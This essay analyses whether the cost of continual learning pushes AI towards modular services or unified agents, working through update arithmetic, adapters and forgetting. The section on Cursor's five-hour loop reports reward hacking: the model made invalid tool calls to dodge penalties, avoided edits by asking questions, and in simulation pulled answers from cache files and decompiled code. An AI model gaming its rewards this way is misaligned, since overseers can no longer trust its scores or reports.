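# Does the cost of continual learning favour modular AI services over unified agents?

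## What the cost argument claims and what its terms mean

Most AI models in use today stop learning when their training ends. Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from experience after release without losing earlier abilities, and many researchers expect advanced AI to need it. The cost argument claims that updating one very general system will cost so much more than updating many specialised ones that developers will build the specialised systems instead. Whether this is right matters to people who work on AI risk, because a general agent and a collection of limited systems would pose different dangers and could give power to different people.

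Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pisa argued for an ecosystem of interacting models in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. One of their reasons was the high cost of retraining "monolithic" models, single large ones that cover many tasks. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) made the cost argument more bluntly in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*. They work for Baseten, a company that sells the infrastructure for running specialised models. The older idea of spreading general ability over many limited systems goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, whose case for it did not rest on the cost of updates.

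### Weights, training and forgetting

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful. When someone uses the model, it takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a reply from its weights without changing them. If a user corrects a chatbot on Monday, it may well make the same mistake on Tuesday unless something outside the network has recorded the correction.

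Developers deliberately separate training from use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a cycle in which a company trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and deploys it. Because the weights are frozen, the test results stay valid until the next version. A model that changed with every conversation would soon differ from the one tested, and hostile users could teach it to be racist, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on learning without retraining, says that most agents built on language models run with frozen weights because of the cost and complexity of repeated updates.

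Another obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses older abilities when it is trained on something new. This can happen because a network's abilities share weights, so new training also changes weights that older abilities depend on. An update can also weaken the network's refusal of dangerous requests, which depends on the same weights.

Most language models are still frozen when deployed. In October 2026 Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed language models as largely static. One exception is the model run by the coding-tool company Cursor. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, distils them into reward signals (scores for which behaviour to strengthen), and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. It can produce a new checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) every five hours.

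A weight update is any change that further training makes to a model's weights. Cursor's is a shared update, because the new version serves every user of the model. A private update applies to only one user or organisation. For example, a law firm might pay for further training on its own past contracts, and no other customer would get the result. The firm would pay the full price of that update, whereas a million customers can split the price of a shared one.

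Replay and adapters are two common techniques for limiting forgetting. Replay mixes old training data into the new. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to the original model, and training changes only those added weights. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which is a good way to amend a recipe but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

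An AI system can learn without changing its weights. A coding assistant can write a team's conventions in a file and read it before each job, or save a working script to reuse as a tool. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to the weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* also uses it for stored memories and revised instructions, and reports that these are arriving first because they are comparatively cheap, easy to inspect and easy to undo. The wider sense suits a discussion of cost better, because a business that wants its assistant to improve has little reason to care where the improvement is stored, apart from the cost.

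### Drexler's services and the unified agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) defined services as tasks performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". For example, a translation service translates one document, uses a limited amount of computing power, and finishes when it returns the text.

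A bounded task can still require enormous knowledge. Drexler gives the example of a translation system that knows history, psychology and engineering in superhuman depth, because this knowledge improves its translations. The system applies all of it to the text it is translating. The bounds limit what the system is for and what it may use, but not how intelligent it is.

Drexler's central thesis is that a collection of limited AI services need not be less capable than one general mind, because the system as a whole can be generally intelligent. He starts by defining general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, with no fixed list of them. Developing a capability is itself work that AI can take over. Suppose a client wants something that no existing service does. One service interprets the request and asks for clarification. Others suggest designs, then build and test a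 candidate, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it from feedback. The new system then joins the pool of services and adds to what the pool can do. No single service has to be able to do everything or rewrite itself while it works. Drexler called the fully developed form of this "comprehensive AI services".

In this scheme, a system can be competent without learning. Drexler imagines a brilliant scientist who has taken a drug that prevents new long-term memories from forming. The scientist no longer learns but is plainly still intelligent. A frozen model is in much the same position. Its improvements come from a separate development process, which can pool the experience of many copies, and they reach users as a new version.

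The alternative to modular services is a unified agent, a single system that learns across all its tasks and uses what it has learned to pursue open-ended goals. If given the goal of building up a publishing house, such a system might translate books, negotiate with printers and hire editors, apply lessons from each job to the others, and never reach a point where the work was done. In workshop slides comparing the two models, Drexler (2019) describes agents as having a single measure of value for everything they do and tending by default to seek resources and autonomy, while each service has an objective for its own task and tends towards completing it.

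Drexler's world includes agents as one class of product that provides services. An early glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, based on his report, counted episodic reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by reward on tasks with a definite end, as services. The unified agent differs because it combines an open-ended goal with learning that runs across all its work.

Drexler meant the model both as a description of where AI was going and as advice on building it safely, and he devoted a chapter to its risks. Part of the description is now dated. In 2019 he wrote that generality was a challenge for AI, and that the networks that recognised faces were distinct from those that played Go or translated, but one chatbot now translates, programs and reads images. His definition of a service still applies, because it concerns what a system does for a client, not how many networks do it. Some doubted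 his wider forecast from the start. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which followed months of conversation with Drexler, treats his ideas as important but is sceptical of many of his conclusions.

### Networks, agents and controllers

Debates about "one superintelligence" or "many services" often run three questions together.

- How many networks are there? The useful count is of sets of weights that someone can retrain separately.
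- Does each system perform bounded services, or does it pursue open-ended goals as an agent?
- How many parties control the systems? In a unipolar world one AI system, or its controller, holds decisive power. In a multipolar world several do.

Modular services are separately updatable AI systems that each do bounded tasks and together cover a wide range of work. This definition requires many networks and bounded systems, but it doesn't specify the number of controllers. Three examples show how freely these properties can be combined.

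| Example | Networks | Service or agent | Controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixture-of-experts chatbot | One | Depends on the job | One, or many if the weights are public |
| A thousand copies of one model in different jobs | One, until copies receive private updates | Services, if every job has an end | One owner, or many customers |
| A firm with a hundred specialist models | A hundred | Services, unless something directs them towards an open-ended goal | One |

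A mixture of experts is a network in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, its active parameters, for any given token, or about 3 per cent. In an early translation model that Drexler discusses, the experts specialised in fine points of syntax and meaning, not in subjects such as contracts or poetry. The word "expert" is misleading because it suggests specialists that could be added and retrained one by one. Developers ordinarily train the experts and the router together and release them as one model, so it makes sense to count them as one network.

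That network can be a service or an agent, depending on how people use it. They can use the same weights to answer a single question, or run them for weeks with tools and a loosely defined task. Control can also spread to other companies while the design stays the same. For example, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot had released for others to use.

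A thousand copies of one model share the same weights, so one update changes them all, even if they work as clerks, tutors and programmers and look from outside like separate specialists. If everything the copies learn is used to update those shared weights, the system has the cross-task learning of a unified agent, though perhaps no open-ended goal. The system is harder to classify if each copy instead has its own adapter, because a single frozen base with a thousand separately trainable adapters is neither clearly one network nor clearly many.

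The firm with a hundred specialists is fully modular, yet one party controls all of it. If that firm held decisive power, the world would be unipolar regardless of how its engineers had arranged the software. Drexler similarly says that automated AI research is compatible with dispersed groups or with strong centralisation, and that rapid progress on proprietary tools could leave one group far ahead. A system made of bounded services also may not be bounded itself. Drexler grants that organisations, or AI agents, that employ services may well pursue resources and self-preservation even where the services themselves have no use for such goals. A coordinating program that had such a goal and could direct a hundred specialists would be an open-ended agent made of many networks.

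### The argument, premise by premise

In its full form the cost argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Advanced AI must keep learning after deployment.
2. Updating a large general model is expensive, and becomes more so as the model grows in size or breadth.
3. Separately updated specialists avoid most of that cost.
4. The saving exceeds what is lost by dividing the system.
5. Developers follow the saving.

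Therefore advanced AI will tend towards modular services.

Many people hold that advanced AI must keep learning. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk, notes that researchers often call continual learning a major missing component of current models, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has called its absence a major bottleneck on the way to general intelligence. The premise would be weaker if frozen models, replaced every few months by better ones, did the work well enough. Transformer quotes two writers who lean towards that view. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even without continual learning.

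Success with notes alone would weaken the argument in another way. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory used feedback from its work to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The agent kept learning, so premise 1 as worded still holds. But nobody had to retrain a large model, so the expense in premise 2 never arose. The cost argument therefore requires that advanced AI must keep changing its weights, which is a stronger claim than premise 1 and harder to establish.

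Premise 2 packs two claims into one sentence. A bigger model needs more computation for every token of training. A broader model has more abilities that an update might disturb and that someone must then test again. Size and breadth usually grow together, but they need not, and evidence about computing bills is no evidence about forgetting. The price of a whole training run does not settle the matter either. Bell and colleagues cite estimates of tens of millions of dollars for models on the scale of GPT-4.5, but an update may need only a small fraction of the original training. (Transformer's statement that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned is too strong; the same article describes how they blend some old data in with the new.)

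The premise would be weaker if updates to very large models cost little compared with the revenue from the users who share them, if forgetting did not worsen with breadth, or if someone found a much cheaper way to alter weights than training. The reports conflict on forgetting. Bell and colleagues cite work in which large pre-trained models forget less, while Transformer mentions evidence that larger ones may forget more. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes one candidate for a cheaper method, in which the model edits its own weights.

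The case for specialists in premise 3 is that a model that only reads X-rays has little else for an update to break. That case would weaken if good specialists had to be nearly as large and broad as the generalist they replaced. Drexler's learned translator suggests that some might, since it does a single job but needs broad knowledge to do it well. A hundred specialists of that sort would each hold a separate copy of the common knowledge, and when that knowledge changed, with a new tax code for instance, their owner might have to pay for the same update a hundred times. Specialists that pass work to one another must also stay compatible as each of them changes, and the cost of a modular system includes testing for this.

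Premise 4 concerns what a divided system loses, mainly the chance for learning from one job to help with another. Drexler thought the loss small for many kinds of knowledge. Learning organic chemistry, for example, helps little with financial management, which is why people learn them separately. Experiments in which shared learners beat specialists would be evidence against this view. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel 2026) reports one from the engineering company Bosch, with data on 25 product configurations over five years. Continual learning methods, which took in new configurations while preserving performance on old ones, predicted better than a set of alternatives that included configuration-specific models, and their cost-related indicators were more than 40 per cent lower. Because a factory's maintenance predictor is very different from a general language model,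 this result is better treated as an example of the relevant evidence than as a test of the premise.

The saving and the loss are also hard to compare, because the saving is in money and the loss is in quality, and how much money a given loss of quality is worth varies from one line of work to another. A buyer who wants invoices sorted may readily take the cheaper system, but a drug company may not if a slightly better prediction is worth millions to it.

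On premise 5, developers can have reasons to forgo a saving. Updates may cost little compared with running models for users. A company may want the most capable model at almost any price, or prefer to sell and maintain one product. If leading developers kept folding specialised products into general ones while the cost of updates rose, that would count against the premise. Trust may also outweigh cost. Gradient Flow, which counts more than 20 startups with some form of continual learning at the core of their business, attributes the slow arrival of weight updates partly to worries about privacy, poisoned data, auditing and rollback. Costs also differ between parties. A developer that spreads the cost of a shared update over millions of users may be content with a generalist, while a hospital that pays for private updates wants a small system, so both kinds of system could grow.

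The cost of updates bears on how many separately trained networks there will be, but it does not make any of them a bounded service. A specialist in trading, for example, could pursue profit without end. To reach modular services in the full sense, the argument needs a further reason to expect bounded tasks, such as Drexler's view that AI systems deliver value by performing services for clients. The argument also implies nothing about the number of controllers.

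## What it costs to update a very large model

The computing cost of a weight update depends mainly on how many weights the model uses for each token and how many tokens the update trains on. Enough is public about the model underneath Cursor's Composer to estimate roughly what updating it would cost.

### The arithmetic of an update

A neural network's parameters are mostly weights arranged in large grids, called matrices. To process a token, a computer multiplies each active weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, so a model with N active parameters needs about 2N operations per token.

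Training on a token takes more computation than running it, because the computer must also work out how to change the weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from an AI company that promotes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), counts the operations. Running a token forward through the network takes one multiply and one add per weight. Going backward takes two of each, one pair to pass the error signal to the previous layer and one to calculate the change to the weight. Training therefore takes three times as much computation as running, or about 6N operations per token for a model with N weights. This count leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, which can add a lot when texts are long.

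Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 and 2.5, has 32 billion active parameters out of 1.04 trillion. Training it on a billion tokens, about as much text as 7,500 long books, takes 6 × 32 billion × 1 billion operations, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰. If one graphics processing unit (GPU) manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, the job takes 480,000 seconds, or roughly 130 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, that costs about $400.

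The update also uses little electricity. If each GPU draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the total is about 130 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an average American home for four or five days.

Leading models are originally trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines. Training a model like Kimi K2.5 on 20 trillion tokens would take 20,000 times the computing and electricity of the billion-token update. Newer models take more of both to train and to update. Kimi K3, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists as the largest open-weight release at its launch in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active.

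| Job | Active parameters | GPU-hours | Rent at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion tokens, small specialist | 3.2 billion | 13 | $40 |
| A billion tokens, Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 133 | $400 |
| A billion tokens, Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 433 | $1,300 |
| 20 trillion tokens, a model like Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 2.7 million | $8 million |

The computation needed to update a model grows in proportion to its active parameters, consistent with premise 2 of the cost argument, but so does the computation needed to run it. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on one, so a company that trains on 1 per cent of the tokens it serves adds about 3 per cent to its computing, whatever the model's size. A developer that can afford to serve a very large model can therefore probably afford to keep training it.

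Dividing the model would save computing but very little money. Suppose a hundred specialists, each with 3.2 billion active parameters, replace the generalist, and each trains on a different hundredth of the billion tokens. Together they need 13 GPU-hours instead of the generalist's 133, saving about $360. But if the tokens contain something that every specialist must learn, each has to train on all the tokens. The total is then about 1,300 GPU-hours, ten times what the generalist needed.

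### Memory, repeated attempts and testing

Updating a model takes memory as well as the computation to process the tokens. In a common arrangement, each weight takes 2 bytes and its gradient (the direction of change just calculated) takes another 2. The optimiser, the program that calculates how far to move each weight, also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per weight, or about 17 terabytes for a model with 1.04 trillion weights.

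An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just storing these numbers would take 208 H100s, compared with 26 for the weights alone at 2 bytes each. Thinking Machines similarly estimates that full training takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model. The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory needed for training, because training also requires records for the inactive weights.

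This memory requirement sets a minimum size for the cluster, but it does not make each update expensive. Those 208 GPUs would process a billion tokens in about 40 minutes, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the optimiser's own calculation takes 0.2 seconds per step on the trillion-parameter model. A large AI company already has such a cluster, but a hospital would have to rent one and would pay mostly for hours spent loading data and fixing faults.

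Reinforcement learning costs more still, because the model must first generate the text it learns from. It attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks said that a model may make 16 or 128 attempts at each task, and that one attempt may take 50 turns. For a thousand tasks and attempts of 100,000 tokens, generating the tokens and then training on them takes about 280 GPU-hours on a model like Kimi K2.5 with 16 attempts per task, and about 2,300 with 128. Both figures assume that the chips generate text as efficiently as they train, which is hard to achieve. In the same interview, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, said that generation should in theory need only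 a third as many GPUs as training, while Dzhulgakov described a conventional cluster that uses twice as many for generation as for training.

A model also learns little from each attempt. Thinking Machines estimates that the usual algorithms extract about one bit per attempt, however long it is, because they receive only a single score at the end. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, the model learns about a thousand times less per token than it does from imitating text.

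A large improvement can cost far more than a billion-token update. According to Digital Applied, a marketing agency relaying Cursor's account, Composer 1.5 used more computing after pretraining (the first, general stage of training) than its base model used during pretraining. An "update" can mean either a $400 refresh or a training effort of that size, and it is still uncertain how much of each an advanced system would need.

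After training, the developer has to test the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that reserves GPUs for a checkpoint, copies the new weights to them and runs the model inside a fixed version of the product. The main test, CursorBench, uses tasks from Cursor engineers' own sessions, with a median of 181 changed lines of code per task. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions by the user.

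Testing an update need not take much computing. Running a thousand tasks three times each, at 100,000 tokens per run, would take about 13 GPU-hours, a tenth of what the billion-token update takes. But Composer only has to be good at software engineering. A general model may also need tests in law, medicine and forty languages, and experts who spend days trying to extract dangerous instructions from it. People also have to write the tests and keep them current. Cursor's research team regularly revises CursorBench because the work developers give agents keeps changing and getting longer.

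Testing costs therefore rise with the number of abilities and the number of releases, but hardly at all with the number of parameters. They favour specialists more than computing costs do. A company that changes one specialist out of a hundred can repeat that specialist's tests and check its connections to the others, whereas a change to a generalist's weights could in principle damage anything it does. How often that happens depends on how much the model forgets old abilities when it learns new ones.

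### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor has shown that a company can complete the whole update cycle within five hours, and so repeat it several times a day. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that software in the user's editor records what people do with Composer's suggestions, and Cursor turns these records into rewards for updating the weights. It then runs the new version through CursorBench and other tests, and releases it if nothing important has become worse.

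Cursor updates its model quickly because reinforcement learning is most reliable when the training data comes from the same version of the model being trained. If Cursor waited weeks, much of its data would come from older versions, and the model could more easily be optimised past the point where higher rewards meant better work. User feedback is noisy even when it is fresh, so each training step needs a large batch of interactions.

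Cursor measured the effect of live updates on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Composer 1.5 also came before the versions built on Kimi K2.5, so the figures do not come from a trillion-parameter model. In the interview about Composer 2, however, Cassano described live updates as current practice, with a new version every few hours.

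The loop also rewarded some unwanted behaviour. Composer calls tools to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these were never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Another part of the reward depended on the model's edits. Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it had not written could not lower its score. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

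Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because real users want their work done and will object, while a simulation just records a higher score. That is plausible for a broken tool call but less reassuring for clarifying questions, which can seem polite to any one user. Cursor caught that problem by monitoring the totals. Simulated training had its own failures. Cursor reports that during the training of Composer 2.5, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and elsewhere decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Somebody has to watch for this in every round of updates, and the cost of updating should include that labour.

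Live updates have not replaced conventional training. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 128 times so that the results can be compared, but with a real user it gets only one attempt, and the user suffers if it goes wrong. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live updating is currently inefficient and leaves GPUs idle for long periods. It also can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't supply feedback. Longer tasks will slow the updates further, since users may judge the work only after several hours.

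A full snapshot of the model takes up about a terabyte, but a single training step changes the weights so slightly that Cursor can send only the differences to users' servers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, these compress to a handful of gigabytes. Dzhulgakov said that the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to swap in the new weights.

Composer supports the claim that specialists can perform well for their price, but undermines the claim that they are cheaper to update. Cassano compares a model to a storage drive with limited space, and wants all of that space to go to software engineering inside Cursor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 in its fast mode cost $0.44 per task on a set of coding benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting scored somewhat higher but cost $4.14. But Composer 2.5 has as many parameters as Kimi K2.5, the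 general model it came from, so specialising it did not reduce the cost of training it on another token.

Cursor is no longer a separate specialist firm. In July 2026, SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The following month, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it, which gave Cursor access to what it called the largest fleet of GPUs in the world.

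### Shared and private updates

Composer's updates are cheap per person because all users receive the same weights. A billion-token update to Kimi K2.5, divided among a million users, takes about half a second of GPU time per user. Even an update a thousand times larger would cost only 40 cents per user at the rent assumed above.

The cost of a private update can't be split among users, but the training can still be cheap because one person produces much less text. Training on a million tokens of someone's letters, corrections and documents would take about eight minutes of GPU time, or about 40 cents. Most of the expense comes afterwards, when the company has to store and run that person's version of the model.

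At 2 bytes per weight, a full copy of Kimi K2.5 takes up 2.1 terabytes, so a million users with a copy each would need 2.1 million terabytes. If a terabyte of storage costs $20 a month, each user's copy costs about $42 a month for storage alone. Compression would reduce this, since a private version probably differs only slightly from the original and could be stored as a set of differences, similar to those Cursor sends. But the servers must rebuild the full weights before they can use them.

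Running the copies is worse because private weights prevent batching. To generate a token, a GPU must read the active weights from its memory and then calculate with them. For 32 billion active weights, reading takes about 19 milliseconds at the H100's memory speed, while the calculation takes about 0.16 milliseconds. In practice many chips divide the job, but the ratio of the two times stays much the same. A chip that served one user at a time would spend over 99 per cent of its time waiting for weights. Providers therefore batch requests from many users who share the same weights, so that each reading serves the whole batch.

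Batching works only if users need the same weights. A private full copy would have to be loaded on at least 26 H100s during a conversation, which would cost $78 an hour at the same assumed rent, and the chips would be idle most of that time. Updating a full copy for each person is the only kind of update that looks too expensive for ordinary customers.

An organisation with enough work of its own can fill its own batches. A bank with ten thousand employees can do this, and so can a single customer who sets several hundred agents to work on the same problem. Cursor, for example, has its own version of Kimi K2.5 and enough users to keep the servers busy. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations or kinds of work, which would divide that traffic again.

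The costs of a private model may fall quickly even though users cannot share them. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar point about running models, where each use adds a cost however many customers there are. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from smaller models catching up with older, larger ones, so it would help someone who wants a private small model more than someone who wants a private trillion-parameter one. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

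### Adapters let private versions share a base

An adapter makes a private version possible without a private copy of the whole model. LoRA assumes that a small update can be described with fewer numbers than there are weights. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA leaves W frozen and uses W + γBA in its place, where γ is a fixed scaling number. A has r rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r, called the rank, is small. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands those back to d numbers.

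The weight matrix W has d² weights and its rank-r adapter has 2dr, so the adapter is 2r/d times the size of W. If W is 8,192 wide and the adapter has rank 4, the adapter has 65,536 trainable weights and W has 67 million frozen ones, a ratio of about 0.1 per cent.

An adapter with 0.1 per cent as many weights as Kimi K2.5 has about a billion weights and takes up 2.1 gigabytes. For a million users, using adapters saves a lot in almost every respect except the amount of computation needed for training.

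| | Full private copies | Private adapters of 0.1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for a million users | 2.1 million terabytes | 2,100 terabytes |
| Storage rent per user, at $20 a terabyte | $42 a month | 4 cents a month |
| Optimiser memory while training one version | 17 terabytes | 17 gigabytes, beside the frozen base |
| Training arithmetic | 6N operations per token | Slightly over 4N |
| Can different users share a batch? | No | Yes, for the frozen base |

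Training an adapter still means running each token forward through the whole model and passing the error back through it. It skips only the third step, calculating changes to the frozen weights. For a d × d weight matrix and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines calculates that this takes 2d² + 6dr multiply-adds per token, compared with 3d² for full training. That is slightly more than two-thirds as many when r is small.

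Adapters make the most difference when many people use the model at once. Because every user has the same W, a server can put all their inputs through it in one batch, then put each user's input through that user's A and B and add the results. Thinking Machines notes that widely used serving programs already do this. GPU memory limits how many adapters can be loaded at once, since a thousand adapters, each 0.1 per cent of the base model's size, take up as much memory as the base model. The provider can keep inactive users' adapters on cheaper storage and load them when needed.

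Earlier results disagreed about whether adapters learn as well as full training, so Thinking Machines compared full training with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tried several learning rates for each method, because the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full training, and using a single rate would have made the comparison unfair. High-rank LoRA learned as much per example as full training on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA did as well as full training even at rank 1.

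The second result is less surprising given how little information each attempt supplies. At one bit per attempt, about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield about 320,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million weights.

LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, which happened sooner at low ranks. In some settings it also did worse with large batches, whatever the rank. It needed adapters in all the layers, or at least in those that hold most of the parameters. The older practice of adapting only the attention layers gave clearly worse results. One of the models tested was a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, so the results extend to that design, though Kimi K2.5 is about 35 times larger.

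A rough calculation suggests that a private user will rarely fill an adapter. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that ordinary training text contains about 1 bit of information per token. At those rates, an adapter with a billion parameters could store the information in about 2 billion tokens, far more than most people write in a lifetime. The usable capacity is smaller, because the storage figure comes from artificial data and very long training, and because learning slows before an adapter is full, but even a hundredth of the calculated capacity would cover 20 million tokens.

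Teaching a model a new science or several years of world events may take hundreds of billions of tokens, more than a small adapter can absorb efficiently. The developer then needs full training, which is expensive but affordable because the cost can be spread across all the users who share the result. Adapters are cheaper and so suit private updates, whose cost is harder to spread.

### Weights that change during a conversation

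Test-time training makes updates even more specific than an adapter for one person, because the model trains on the text it is processing and each conversation or document gets its own weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a chatbot that its developer updates every hour from the internet. That chatbot changes over time but is the same for everybody at any given moment, whereas each human brain learns from one person's life.

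TTT-E2E is a method for handling long texts. A standard model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, which becomes slow as the text grows. TTT-E2E uses only the last 8,000 or so. To retain information from before that, the model predicts each token as it processes the text, and about every thousand tokens it adjusts some of its weights based on its errors. The weights can then preserve the general content of the earlier text, but not its exact wording.

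Ordinary pretraining makes a model useful without further updates, but does not prepare it to learn well from new text. Tandon and colleagues therefore trained in two loops. The inner loop updates the model on a text, as would happen in use, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the model predicts well after such updates. To protect older knowledge, the inner loop changes only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and each of those has a frozen layer beside it. In a model with 760 million parameters, the inner loop could change 88 million.

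With 3 billion parameters, the model predicted text slightly better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed texts of that length 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at exact recall. In three versions of a test that involved finding a planted string in a text of 128,000 tokens, it succeeded 3 to 6 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 99 per cent for full attention. Training was also 3.4 times slower at the short lengths used for most pretraining.

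Developers may be able to avoid most of that training compute by adding the ability to a finished model, as Tandon and colleagues suggested. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) used a related method to add it to four existing models, with between 100 million and 2 billion tokens of extra training. For the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters, 400 million tokens were enough. By the 6N rule, that is about 13 GPU-hours.

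Serving the model could be the greater difficulty. Each conversation needs its own copy of the weights that change, so other users' requests cannot share those layers. The chips stay busy while the model reads input, because it processes a thousand tokens with each version of the weights before updating them. They are less busy when it writes, because it produces one token at a time and has to load those private layers from memory for a single user.

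The copies would also be large. If the same 12 per cent of weights changed in a model the size of Kimi K3, each open conversation would need about 650 gigabytes. By comparison, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports that the cache Kimi K3's attention reads from takes up 22.9 gibibytes (about 25 gigabytes) for a million-token text. The share of weights that changes might well be lower in a larger model, but nobody has published such a test at that scale. Still, unless researchers can shrink the part that changes, keeping a text in the cache will often be cheaper than training the model on it.

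### Separate adapters or separate models

The expensive updates are private ones that change all the weights, and most of their cost comes after training. A shared update needs a big cluster and careful testing, but a developer with millions of users can afford both. The cost argument for modular services is therefore weaker than claimed. When customers need a model to learn different things, computing costs give developers a reason to store separately what each customer's version has learned, but to share the large base. A hundred thousand customers can each have an adapter that makes the model behave differently, while nearly all the weights they use are the same.

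Separate models make more sense for a customer that has more to teach than an adapter can hold and enough traffic to fill its own batches. They also make sense where a small model does the job well enough. Cursor runs one such model, Tab, alongside Composer. Tab completes code as the programmer types, and it is very small because it has to respond almost immediately. In such cases, the speed and price of running the model matter more than the price of updating it.

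Adapters have maintenance costs as well as storage costs. Each one is a correction to a particular set of base weights, so it may need retraining after a shared update to the base. Retraining a million adapters on a million tokens each would take roughly 90,000 GPU-hours, or about $270,000. A large provider could afford that a few times a year, but not every five hours.

Testing could take more computing than that. If each private version had to pass the 13-hour set of tests described earlier, a million versions would need 13 million GPU-hours, about five times as many as the original training run. A provider would have to test only a sample of the versions, restrict what an adapter can change, or leave customers to find the faults.

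## Whether forgetting makes breadth expensive

Computing costs alone give a developer little reason to split a general model into specialists. Forgetting could be a stronger reason if it costs more to prevent and repair in a model that knows more.

### How new training overwrites old abilities

Even a network with two weights can forget. Suppose it multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. Both weights are 1, so when both inputs are 1 the network outputs 2, which is correct. In the next training example, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct output is 3.

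The network's answer to this new question is 1, which is too low. Training changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. The second weight's input was 0, so it contributed nothing, and training raises only the first weight, from 1 to 3. That corrects the new answer but changes the answer to the old question from 2 to 4.

The network could have answered both questions correctly, with weights of 3 and −1. Training did not reach those weights because the new data left out the old question, so wrong answers to it were not penalised. Replay puts the old question back into the data, and training then moves towards weights that answer both correctly.

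Some new training causes no forgetting. If the new inputs are 1 and −1 and the answer should be 2, training raises the first weight to 2 and lowers the second to 0. These changes cancel out on the old question, so its answer is still 2. Large networks have many more ways to make harmless changes like this. According to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, wider networks forget less partly because the changes different tasks require overlap less.

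McCloskey and Cohen named catastrophic forgetting in the 1980s. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), they called it catastrophic because it was so much worse than forgetting in humans.

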